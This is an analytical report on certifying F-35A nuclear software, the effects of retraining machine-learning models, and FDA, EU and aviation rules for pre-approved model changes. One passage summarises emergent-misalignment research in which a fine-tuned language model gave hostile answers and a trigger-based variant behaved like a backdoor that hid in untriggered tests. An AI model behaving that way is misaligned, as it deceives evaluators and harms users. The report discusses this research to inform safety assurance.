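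Breaking Defense reported that Air Combat Command expects all Air Force F-35As to be in a "nuclear certified configuration". That is hard to reconcile with a permanent hold on software updates, because the whole F-35A fleet would then have to fly old software to keep a role that only designated units have.

The statement makes more sense if "configuration" refers mainly to hardware. In 2019 the U.S. Air Force was funding wiring for an additional mission select switch and a nuclear consent switch. It could equip every jet with such parts and load the certified software only where the mission required it. If the command meant software too, the fleet would have to move together from one certified release to the next, and the Air Force would have to certify releases regularly. The command declined to give Breaking Defense operational details, so either reading is possible.

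### Certifying selected releases again

The Air Force has planned delta certifications of changed F-35As since at least 2019. It has not publicly named a second certified software release, but the first certification suggests what could slow down the next one.

The verifiers finished their report on 21 June 2021. That October, the Safety Center's weapons safety chief objected to their methods in a memorandum titled "Violation of Independence". They had tested the software in a laboratory owned by Lockheed Martin, on equipment that the company's engineers configured and operated. Lockheed Martin had also helped them find the code for the nuclear role. The company was reluctant to give them access to all its source code and laboratories, so it provided the nuclear code and made representatives of each software domain available.

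The F-35 programme office replied that the Air Force had no F-35A laboratory of its own because Lockheed Martin owned the equipment and software. The office and the Safety Center agreed on how to proceed in December 2021. The Center approved the nuclear safety design on 20 July 2022, 13 months after the verifiers' report, and the complete design certification took another two months.

The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the verifiers had remained independent and that the Air Force had met its requirements. In March 2024 the Safety Center disputed the verifiers' independence but agreed that the aircraft had eventually met the rules. The Inspector General replied that the Center had not documented a breach of any regulation.

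The Safety Center has the stronger case on what happened, because the verifiers themselves wrote that they "had to rely on LM at certain times". The Inspector General has a good point about the rules, which did not define independence clearly or explain how verifiers could use a contractor's laboratory. The dispute reveals little about whether the code is safe, because the Inspector General checked documents, signatures and procedures but did not evaluate the technical accuracy of the certification.

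The next full examination will face the same difficulty unless the Air Force gets its own laboratory or better access to Lockheed Martin's. Under the Department of the Air Force manual, developers and verifiers may share a laboratory, but not at the same time, so nuclear verification can take laboratory time from the developers of the next release. The Air Force planned to publish clearer rules in April 2025 but missed that date.

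The public figures do not include a price for certifying another software release. Lockheed Martin's nuclear contract had a ceiling of $83.1 million in November 2018, according to a Pentagon announcement reproduced by HigherGov, which collects government contract and budget data. That sum excluded the government's own costs. It covered developing, integrating, certifying and testing the hardware and software for the first time, so certifying a later release should cost much less.

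### A hypothetical release schedule

As a hypothetical example, suppose developers issue a release every 6 months and certifying one takes 15 months. The certifiers handle one release at a time and always start on a release day. Nuclear aircraft load each release as soon as it is certified.

The certifiers start certifying the month 0 release immediately and finish in month 15. They wait until month 18 for the next release and finish certifying it in month 33. They skip the releases of months 6 and 12, so they certify every third release. The first certified release is 15 months old when the aircraft get it and 33 months old when the next certified release replaces it. During that time, the nuclear aircraft go from two releases behind the newest to five.

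More generally, suppose releases come every *r* months and certification takes *c* months. The certifiers can take every *n*th release, where *n* is *c*/*r* rounded up to a whole number. The age of the certified software then ranges from *c* to *c* + *nr* months. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Releases certified | Age of certified software, in months |
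| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Every third | 15 to 33 |
| Monthly releases | Every fifteenth | 15 to 30 |
| Yearly releases | Every second | 15 to 39 |
| Certification in 12 months | Every second | 12 to 24 |
| Two efforts at a time | Two of every three | 15 to 27 |
| Three efforts at a time | All | 15 to 21 |

Faster releases do little to keep the nuclear aircraft's software current, because certification remains the bottleneck. Cutting certification by three months helps more, since the certifiers can then start on a new release the day they finish the previous one. Running several certifications at once also helps, but running three would require three teams and enough laboratory time for all of them. If isolation allowed the Air Force to replace certification with one month of regression tests, the software would be between 1 and 7 months old.

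The 15 months in the example match the time between the F-35A verifiers' final report and the design certification. That period included the dispute over independence but not the verification, so another certification could take more or less time. Verifiers can also start before a release comes out. On the F-35A, they finished their report about three months before squadrons received the software. Starting that early would make certified software newer than in the example.

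### Isolating the nuclear critical software

Recent budget papers provide some evidence of regular testing. According to HigherGov's summary of the U.S. Air Force's fiscal 2026 budget request, the nuclear project includes software regression testing, flight tests and tests of the aircraft monitor and control system. The Air Force is also updating the nuclear safety documents. It did not mention regression testing in its 2019 description of the project.

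The Air Force therefore appears to be checking new software for effects on the nuclear role. It would run such tests if the aircraft's nuclear software were isolated, but also if it were preparing a release for full certification. The summary does not specify whether these are the nuclear safety regression tests in the Air Force manual or ordinary tests of the aircraft's software.

The cost of this work is also unclear. The Air Force requested $48.4 million for fiscal 2026 for the whole F-35 Squadrons budget line, which covers the nuclear work and several other projects. It spent $89.0 million on that line in fiscal 2024, compared with the $15.6 million it had planned in 2019. If the nuclear project caused much of the increase, keeping the F-35A certified costs far more than the Air Force expected, but other projects may have caused it.

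Lockheed Martin could give the verifiers the nuclear code without the rest, so its engineers can at least identify that code. Since the verifiers needed help to find it and dealt with several software domains, the nuclear functions are probably spread across the software. Strict memory partitions could still protect them, but the independent organisation would have more boundaries to check. It would also need to see enough of the conventional software to confirm that none of it can affect the nuclear part. If it saw only code the developer had selected, it would have to rely on the developer's word for some of that separation.

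The Air Force has not published how the F-35A's processors separate nuclear functions from other functions, which programs share memory with the nuclear functions, or whether conventional software sends them data. It has also not disclosed whether the Safety Center allows any F-35A software to change without a new safety certification. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the aircraft meets the conditions for continuous delivery.

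The Air Force probably combines the three strategies, keeping nuclear units on a certified release for some time, using regression tests to clear limited changes, and certifying a newer release when the improvements justify the work. This is an inference from the budget and the rules, and no official has described such a policy.

### Nuclear certification on TR-3 computers

Neither the Air Force nor the F-35 programme office appears to have confirmed that the F-35A is certified for the B61-12 with TR-3 computers. In 2019 the Air Force planned to finish that certification by the end of fiscal 2024, but the American services still had no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft at the end of fiscal 2025. Certifying an interim software release for the bomb would have made little sense, because the later combat-capable release would have needed its own certification work.

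Press reports do not fill the gap:

- The Air Force's fiscal 2022 budget request moved the expected certification back a year to fiscal 2026, Exchange Monitor (2021) reported, even though NATO needed it by January 2024. The later date may have referred to a configuration such as TR-3, or it may just have been too pessimistic.
- Defense Daily's *Air Force Aims For F-35 Nuclear Certification in January*, from September 2023, warned that jets with the proper avionics might arrive months after the certification. This probably referred to the halted TR-3 deliveries, but the Air Force certified the F-35A the next month without waiting for them.
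- Army Recognition's *U.S. F-35A fighter jets validate B61-12 nuclear bomb for NATO deterrent* presented the August 2025 drops as the last technical step before deployment. By then the aircraft had been certified for almost two years. Sandia's description of the tests does not mention which computers the aircraft had.

TR-3 changes much more than the processor's speed. The U.S. Air Force described an upgrade with commercial operating systems, new connections between the computer's modules, and modified middleware, the software through which programs exchange data. It would also give the aircraft a new messaging architecture. Any of these parts that carries a critical signal could affect that signal.

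The move to a new processor, called re-hosting, should trigger another cross-check analysis of the nuclear critical software. Supporting software such as navigation may need a new technical evaluation. The developer could not easily avoid this work by showing that the compiled program is unchanged, because compiling for a different processor usually changes it.

The Department of the Air Force generally forbids commercial software in nuclear systems unless its source code is available and the developer has fully reviewed it. Real-time operating systems, which guarantee that tasks finish on time, are exempt from the source code review if they meet separate requirements. Lockheed Martin would have to show that TR-3's commercial operating systems qualify under one of these rules.

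Until the Air Force certifies TR-3, converting a nuclear TR-2 aircraft would take it out of its certified configuration. The service therefore has a good reason to convert its nuclear squadrons late. The number of aircraft that depend on a TR-3 certification is also growing. Lockheed Martin's *Lot 15-17 Fact Sheet* lists 398 aircraft in the first three TR-3 production batches, although this includes F-35Bs and F-35Cs, which have no nuclear role.

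### What this means for allied fleets

The missing confirmation matters most to countries whose first F-35As have TR-3 computers. Belgium is probably one of them. Lockheed Martin presented the first Belgian aircraft in December 2023, after TR-3 production had begun and while deliveries were on hold. The first jets reached Belgium in October 2025, according to the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. If the whole Belgian fleet has TR-3, it cannot take over the nuclear role until the Air Force certifies those computers and a Belgian unit passes its own inspection.

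Germany is buying 35 F-35As to replace its Tornados, and Lockheed Martin had moved production to TR-3 by the time it began building them. If certification came late, Germany would have to keep Tornados in the nuclear role longer or accept a gap in that role. Belgium would face the same choice with its F-16s.

Italy has more freedom because it was flying F-35As long before TR-3 deliveries began. It could use TR-2 aircraft for the nuclear role, as the Netherlands did in 2024. Both countries would then have to keep enough TR-2 jets in the certified configuration while the rest of their fleets moved to newer configurations.

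Certification of the American software may not automatically cover allied aircraft. The "US" in 30P06.041-US presumably marks a version for the United States, and an ally's version may differ in some functions. The Dutch case suggests that the certifying offices can approve allied aircraft, but they have not disclosed whether the Dutch jets run the American version or a separately examined one.

Britain will join the nuclear mission later. In June 2025 its government confirmed plans to buy at least 12 F-35As in place of the same number of F-35Bs, according to Aviation Week's *UK Confirms F-35A Order Plans To Boost Nuclear Mission*. The F-35Bs Britain already flies cannot perform it because their lift fan, which allows them to land vertically, leaves too little room in the weapon bay for the B61-12, according to European Security & Defence's *UK to purchase F-35As* (2025).

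The British aircraft will be new, so they will have TR-3 or later computers. If they come with the further hardware changes planned for the 41-series software, even a completed TR-3 certification might not cover them. The Royal Air Force will also have to rebuild its nuclear experience, because it gave up its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998, as Janes reported in July 2026.

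## 2025 and 2026: what retraining a model does to a certified configuration

The Air Force can already change what an F-35 recognises without replacing the aircraft's main software, by updating the mission data files that describe the radars and other transmitters a pilot may meet. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that it had tested a machine-learning model for part of this recognition task, and that engineers had retrained it between flights. Retraining changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input.

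There is no public evidence that any machine-learning model helps control the B61-12. The rules on nuclear weapon software are still useful for examining retraining because they detail what engineers must show after a change.

### Mission data files

According to *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026), the F-35 recognises an enemy radar by comparing its signal with a built-in library of radio-frequency signatures. The aircraft still flags a signal that is missing from the library or transmitted in an unusual way, but it gives the pilot less specific information.

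This happened on patrols along NATO's eastern flank after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, then head of the 388th Fighter Wing, described a Russian SA-20 air defence system that his jet did not identify, although intelligence had reported one there. He thought the radar might be using a mode reserved for wartime. Personnel on the ground updated the data and reloaded it into the jet, and NATO aircraft could then identify the system.

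Analysts at the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida do this work for the whole Air Force. They receive data on unfamiliar emissions from around the world and send updated mission data files to the aircraft. The process can take months for older aircraft but only hours for a growing number of systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). It is unclear which pace applies to the F-35.

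Engineers can predict fairly well what a new library entry will do. Suppose, as a simplification, that the aircraft picks the stored signature closest to the signal it receives. A new entry then changes the result only for signals that are closer to it than to any older entry. Engineers can find the old entries that resemble the new one and test those first. If the new entry causes trouble, they can delete it and restore the previous behaviour exactly.

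### The retraining test at Nellis

Lockheed Martin (2026) tested a model that identifies emitters, which are sources of radio signals such as radars. The company flew the test, which it calls Project Overwatch, from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. It describes the flight as the first in which a tactical AI model made an identification itself and showed it on the pilot's display.

During the flight, the model resolved ambiguous emitter identifications. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters and retrained the model "within minutes" to recognise the new class. They reloaded the updated model for the next flight, within the same mission planning cycle.

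Lockheed Martin's account supports the claim that engineers can retrain and reload the model quickly. But the company published no accuracy figures or results from a later flight, so the account does not show whether the retrained model recognised the new emitter in the air or still recognised all the old ones. Trevithick points out that the total turnaround time is also unknown, because the company did not disclose how long it took to get the flight data to the engineers and the new model back to the aircraft.

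The model is not in service. A company spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the company had funded the work with its own money and had no specific Air Force contract for it. Sources told The Jerusalem Post they were unsure how long the technology would take to enter operational use. In the test, the pilot saw both the existing system's identification and the model's.

### Changed weights under the Air Force manual

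The Department of the Air Force counts data files that affect a nuclear weapon system as software, so new model weights would be a software change even if nobody edited the surrounding program. This is an inference, since the manual does not mention machine learning.

The checks required after retraining would depend on what the model was connected to. The table shows how the manual's guidelines would apply to a hypothetical model on a nuclear-certified aircraft.

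| Role of the hypothetical model | Likely check after retraining | Continuous delivery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affects or validates a critical signal, or shares a memory partition with software that does | Cross-check analysis | No |
| Carries targeting data or supplies navigation information | Technical evaluation | No |
| Sends other data to nuclear critical software from a separate partition | Regression testing, if the Safety Center orders it | Unlikely |
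| Sends nothing to nuclear critical software and has a separate partition | Automatic regression testing | Possible |

A model in the nuclear critical part would have trouble passing even its first examination. The developer must trace every nuclear surety requirement to the smallest unit of software, typically a function or procedure. In a neural network, engineers can assign a requirement to the model as a whole, but an individual weight usually has no purpose they could name. Under the manual, source code should also be intelligible and easy to audit, even when a tool has generated it. The code that runs a network can be short and readable, but most of the network's behaviour comes from its weights.

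Statement coverage testing, one of the manual's preferred tests, would be almost useless for such a model. Nuclear software must not contain unused code, and the Department of the Air Force recommends checking this by recording whether each statement runs during the tests. A simple neural network performs the same calculations for every input, so a single input could produce nearly complete coverage without showing how the network answers any other input.

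If the model did pass, retraining it would restart the work, because the developer must put every change to controlled software through the complete testing process used for the original code. Before fielding, the programme office must also show that the operational configuration is identical to the certified one, for example through a bit-for-bit comparison, which would fail if even one weight had changed.

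The verifiers would also have trouble rebuilding the software independently. For a model, rebuilding means repeating the training, which usually involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Unless the developer controlled all of these, the verifiers would get a different file. They could instead accept the weights as an input and check only that the aircraft has the approved file. But that check would not detect tampering with the training data, because it would not show which data had produced the weights. The encryption or digital signatures that protect critical software in transit would not detect it either.

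Learning during a mission would conflict with the rules even more directly. Trevithick describes a long-term goal of electronic warfare, a system that analyses an unknown signal and updates itself in flight. After such an update, the aircraft would no longer match its certified configuration, even if a developer might argue that the ban on self-modifying code does not cover weights, since they are data and not instructions.

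The rules are far easier to meet for a model outside the nuclear critical part. If the model ran in a separate partition and sent nothing to the nuclear critical part, the programme could seek permission to load new weights as often as it liked. Retraining a network without changing its size leaves its memory use and number of calculations about the same, so it may disturb neighbouring software less than an ordinary code change.

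Nuclear safety regression tests do not check whether the model identifies radars correctly, so a retrained model could pass them every time even if it had become less accurate.

### When the model only informs the pilot

Partitions cannot stop information from reaching the weapon controls through the pilot. In the manual, every critical signal starts with human intent, and pilots form their intent partly from what they see on their displays.

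The Air Force exempts mission planning software from nuclear safety design certification because the operator establishes intent later, when entering the targeting data. By the same reasoning, a model that only showed the pilot a radar's identity would probably be exempt.

The comparison with mission planning is imperfect, though. Someone who enters targeting data can check it against the plan and the orders, often without much time pressure. A pilot who sees a new radar warning may have only seconds and no other source of information. Andrle was in a better position because he had intelligence reports that did not depend on the jet's identification.

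Requiring two human confirmations before release protects against accidental actions, but it does not solve this problem. If a pilot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each confirmation by accident, independently of the other, the chance of giving both by accident would be one in a million. But a pilot who believed a false display could give both confirmations deliberately. The chance of that would depend on how often the display misled the pilot, and requiring a second confirmation would hardly reduce it.

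Other safeguards limit the harm. A pilot may not decide alone to use a nuclear weapon, and a mistaken radar identification does not supply the orders or the code needed to use one, or change the target's coordinates. A more realistic danger is that the mistake leads a pilot on an authorised mission to choose a bad route, fly into the range of a missile battery or turn back without reason. If the aircraft were shot down, the bomb's own protections against accidents would matter most.

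The Department of the Air Force also tells designers to avoid systems in which a person must act to prevent a critical signal, such as one that prearms the weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. This rules out a design in which a model's recommendation takes effect unless the pilot vetoes it. Software may automate the final release, but only after the pilot gives the required confirmations. The pilot can still withdraw consent before release, so wrong information remains a concern until then.

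The authorities responsible for weapon system safety rules and technical orders could close more of the gap, for example by telling crews to switch off the model's output on nuclear missions. Showing two identifications side by side, as in the Nellis test, also helps if the old system and the model make different mistakes, but it helps less if engineers built both from the same data. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the pilot would remain entirely responsible for the final decision, but being responsible does not help the pilot notice an error.

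### Why retraining differs from a patch

An impact analysis of ordinary software starts from the code that changed. If a developer corrects a function that converts feet to metres, engineers can list the functions that call it, the data it writes and the tests that cover them. The Department of the Air Force relies on this kind of tracing to determine the extent of regression testing. The analysis can miss effects, and the 30R08 testers found many functions that had stopped working. But it gives engineers a starting point, and code in a protected partition stays unchanged.

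A neural network offers no comparable list. Let *f*(*x*, *w*) be the score that a network with weights *w* gives to one possible answer for input *x*. In the simplest form of training, a step on a new example *z* changes the weights by

Δ*w* = −η ∇*L*(*z*),

where *L*(*z*) is the network's error on the new example, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. For a small step, the score for some other input *x* changes by about

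∇*f*(*x*, *w*) · Δ*w*.

This product is zero only if the step does not change the weights that matter for *x*, or if the effects of the changes cancel out. Ordinary training on *z* enforces neither condition. Training a network to recognize a new radar can therefore change its scores for radars absent from the new data.

Most of these changes do no harm. The network's answer changes only when another answer's score overtakes the leading one. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the other answers. Engineers can rerun their old tests to look for changed answers, but they can't tell from the new weights which tests they can skip.

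### Cases that a better model newly gets wrong

A model can improve on average and still fail on cases that its predecessor got right. Researchers call these failures negative flips. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on 10,000 test cases, with 300 gains and 200 losses:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
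| Old model wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Errors fall from 500 to 400, but 200 of those 400 are new. If examiners had written restrictions to deal with the old model's 500 errors, those restrictions might not cover the new ones. The new errors could also be mostly on one type of radar. If the test set contained 200 examples of that type, the new model could fail on all of them and still score higher than the old one.

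The rise from 95% to 96% could come from 100 gains and no losses, or from 500 gains and 400 losses. To count the losses, engineers have to compare the two models case by case.

Adding a new class, as in the Nellis test, is a common cause of negative flips. For *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on half the classes in a data set, then trained a new version on all of them. They did this with ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and with the smaller CIFAR100. The table shows results for the old classes only, as percentages of test images. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

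| Update | Error before | Error after | Newly wrong | Newly right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, same network design | 25.55 | 28.40 | 9.15 | 6.30 |
| ImageNet, larger network | 25.55 | 22.32 | 6.14 | 9.37 |
| ImageNet, larger network, trained to preserve margins | 25.55 | 19.23 | 3.79 | 10.11 |
| CIFAR100, only the last layer retrained | 13.28 | 19.44 | 7.08 | 0.92 |

The larger network was better on the old classes, yet it newly misclassified about one old-class image in 16. Ricci and colleagues attribute these new errors partly to shrinking margins, because a network must fit more classes into the same space. New classes can also interfere with similar old ones. In a small demonstration, adding dogs made it harder for the network to recognise cats. A new radar that resembles an old one might have a similar effect.

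Retraining only the last layer left most of the weights unchanged but did not prevent the problem. The last layer helps produce every answer, so a change there can affect any class.

The researchers reduced the flips with a method that favours the old classes. It adds a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores during training, but not in use, which forces the network to learn the old classes more firmly. It also trains the network to imitate the old model and a separately trained new one, especially where those models are right. With the larger network, the method cut the share of old-class images that became newly wrong from 6.14% to 3.79% in one version and 3.49% in another.

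These rates do not predict how an emitter model would behave. The researchers trained every ImageNet model from scratch, which they describe as the setting with the most negative flips. Lockheed Martin retrained its model in minutes and probably started from the existing weights. But the results show that higher accuracy, even on the old classes alone, is not enough evidence that a new version still gets the old cases right.

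Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of openly available models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. In the set of programming problems they compared, the old version had solved between 43 and 125, depending on the update. The new version failed on 10 to 17 of these, so every update lost at least 8% of the old successes.

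Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which cases would flip, which would let examiners concentrate on the risky ones. One predictor they tested was the old model's confidence, since a model might be more likely to lose answers it was unsure of. They measured how often the old model was less confident on a randomly chosen flip than on a randomly chosen case that stayed right, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 74% to 84% on one multiple-choice test but only 44% to 64% on the programming problems.

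No other signal worked best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped. The researchers also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired 29% of the flips in one programming test and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other cases they found no clear net gain, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new model had answered correctly.

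The programming set is small, and a new version of a language model usually differs from the old one by far more than a few minutes of retraining. Even so, the results are evidence against a lighter nuclear examination that retests only the cases a signal marks as risky.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Retraining a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour outside that task. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, a language model trained on one kind of bad example starts to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

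Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight of these questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers selected the eight questions, so 20% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

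The broad misalignment did not appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. An examiner who looked only at the code in the two data sets could therefore have missed why one led to broad misalignment and the other did not.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It then gave misaligned answers mainly when the trigger was present, so it would have looked safe in tests without the trigger. This matters for a cross-check analysis, which has to search for deliberately planted faults.

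An emitter model that can only choose from a list of radar types could not produce hostile text, but retraining it could still have side effects on inputs very different from the new training data. Testing only the new emitter class would not reveal them.

### Evidence about very rare failures

Rerunning 10,000 recorded cases after each retraining is cheap, and a developer can automate it. Very rare failures are much harder to rule out, as with the F-35A's 87 test flights. By the same formula, showing at 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million takes *n* independent trials without a failure, where

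*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000.

If the model fails once, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

A computer that ran 100 trials per second would finish three million in a little over eight hours. Finding three million independent trials that represent real use is harder. Successive recordings of one radar during one flight resemble each other, so thousands of them may count as only a few independent trials. An enemy can also use a wartime radar mode that appears in none of the recordings.

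After retraining, those three million trials are evidence about the old weights. With a traceable patch, engineers can keep the evidence for any code they can show is unchanged and isolated from the patch. A retrained network has no part isolated from the change if all its weights contribute to each answer.

Some of the old evidence can still help. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

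P(new model fails) ≤ P(old model fails) + P(answers differ).

Engineers can count how often the old and new models give different answers without knowing which answer is right, so they can use unlabelled recordings. They would have to leave out the new emitter class, where the answers should differ. If the models agreed on three million independent inputs, engineers could be 95% confident that the models differ on fewer than one in a million. Combined with the old result, this would put the new model's failure rate on inputs outside the new class below two in a million, with at least 90% confidence.

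The comparison would need another three million independent inputs after every retraining, and useful models may fail it. At the 6.14% rate of negative flips that Ricci and colleagues measured for the larger network, the old and retrained models would have a 96% chance of disagreeing at least once in the first 50 comparisons.

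## 2024 to 2026: approving changes to a model before they are made

An authority can approve changes to a model in advance if it wants to avoid both banning retraining and examining every retrained model. The developer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and the authority reviews this plan together with the first version of the product. Later versions that follow the plan need no new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a detailed system of this kind for medical devices, and calls the document a predetermined change control plan.

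### The three parts of an FDA plan

A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving a plan for changes to machine-learning devices in advance, so that those changes would not need a new application. Congress put this exemption into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's advice on how to write a plan, however, is not binding.

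The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The details below come from the December 2024 edition, which has the same three-part plan.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Typical examples are retraining the model on new data of the same kind and accepting images from a new make of scanner. The manufacturer must also state how often it will update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will get the same update. No change may take the device beyond its intended use.

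The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- *data management*: where new data will come from, who will label them, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people developing the model;
- *retraining*: which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt a retraining;
- *performance evaluation*: the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed beforehand;
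- *updates*: how new versions will reach users, what users will learn about them, and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards.

The FDA also suggests questions for manufacturers to answer in the protocol, such as how they will stop someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data and whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with each change against the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect.

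The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical patient monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can send a retrained version that meets this condition directly to hospitals. In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer may not advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

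Comparing each update with the original device prevents a slow decline. Suppose the first version detects 95% of emergencies and each update is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it. After ten updates, sensitivity could fall to 85% without any update failing its test. If every version must stay within one point of the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 94%. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest one.

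These averages can still hide negative flips. A manufacturer could set a limit on these flips in its protocol, but the FDA does not specifically ask for one.

If a new version misses its pass marks and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and drop the change. A change that departs from the plan will probably require a new application, and selling a device changed in this way can be illegal. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA approval too, because a manufacturer could otherwise relax a pass mark after seeing the results.

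### An authorised device

On 9 January 2026 the FDA cleared AliveCor's software for interpreting electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The clearance includes a plan for future changes that allows AliveCor to retrain the model and install new weights but not to change its architecture, according to Innolitics (2026), which keeps a database of FDA clearances. A qualified physician must review the software's output before anyone acts on it. AliveCor tested the software on a million recordings from 400,000 patients and conducted no clinical trial.

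Public descriptions of other plans can be vaguer. Innolitics' *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)*, about a heart-failure algorithm from the company Anumana, mentions only "future performance enhancements". The full plan presumably contains more, but a hospital could not tell from this phrase what might change.

Few manufacturers use the system so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Public documents for 72% of the plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment.

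The share could be low even if plans work well, because the FDA finalized its guidance only in December 2024 and a manufacturer that expects no major changes does not need a plan. But there is still little experience to show whether devices stay safe after many updates of this kind.

Other countries may follow. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, finished a document on how its members could adopt such plans. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the document requires changes to stay within a device's original intended use, as the FDA does. Revising a plan would probably require a new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor revisions without one.

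### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk AI systems. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider had determined the changes by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

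Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes, or if another change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance. A civilian system that went through an upgrade like the F-35's move to TR-3 would therefore probably need a new assessment.

The Act would not apply to a model built only for the F-35. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the copy in ETO's legislation database. If a supplier also sold a signal-recognition product to civilian customers, the Act could still cover the product's civilian use.

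### What civil aviation proposes

Civil aviation is closer to the F-35's situation than medicine is, but its rules for machine learning are unfinished. In late 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal gives technical guidance on meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation.

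The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), it includes systems trained by supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, engineers train a model on labelled examples, while in unsupervised learning the model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

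Two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, are writing a more technical document on how to develop aircraft equipment that uses machine learning and show that it is safe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, gives a target of June 2027 for a separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions.

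The FAA also belongs to the group that helped EASA develop its proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Its membership makes similar American rules more likely but does not commit the FAA to any policy on retraining.

Civil aviation has not clearly settled whether an approved component may keep learning in flight. The authorities seem to be starting with models that engineers train before release, since they are leaving at least part of reinforcement learning until later. Researchers are already proposing longer-term supervision. For example, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a conference paper from the University of the Witwatersrand, proposes a method for continuous safety assurance over a system's whole life, but it is not a rule that an aircraft manufacturer could use today.

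Medical and EU rules are more open to models that keep learning while in use. The FDA will consider plans for updating a model automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates. It will also consider updates that differ between hospitals or patients. If 100 aircraft each learned from their own flights, the Air Force could soon have 100 different configurations to examine.

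### Comparison with the Air Force rules

The Air Force treats nuclear critical software differently from software that a programme has isolated from it, so each has its own column below.

| | Air Force: nuclear critical software | Air Force: isolated software | FDA: device with a plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who verifies a changed version? | An independent organisation | The developer, through automatic tests that an independent organisation has reviewed | The manufacturer, under a protocol the FDA has reviewed |
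| Does the authority examine each release? | Yes | No, once it has approved the arrangement | No, if the release follows the plan |
| What triggers a full review? | A change to the code, build tools or processor | A change to the nuclear critical software, or many smaller changes around it | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan |

Under both the Air Force's arrangement for isolated software and an FDA plan, the authority approves a process and lets the developer issue releases under it. The Air Force skips certification because an independent organisation has confirmed that the changes cannot affect nuclear safety, whereas an FDA plan covers changes that could significantly affect safety, which the FDA accepts because it has already reviewed the tests.

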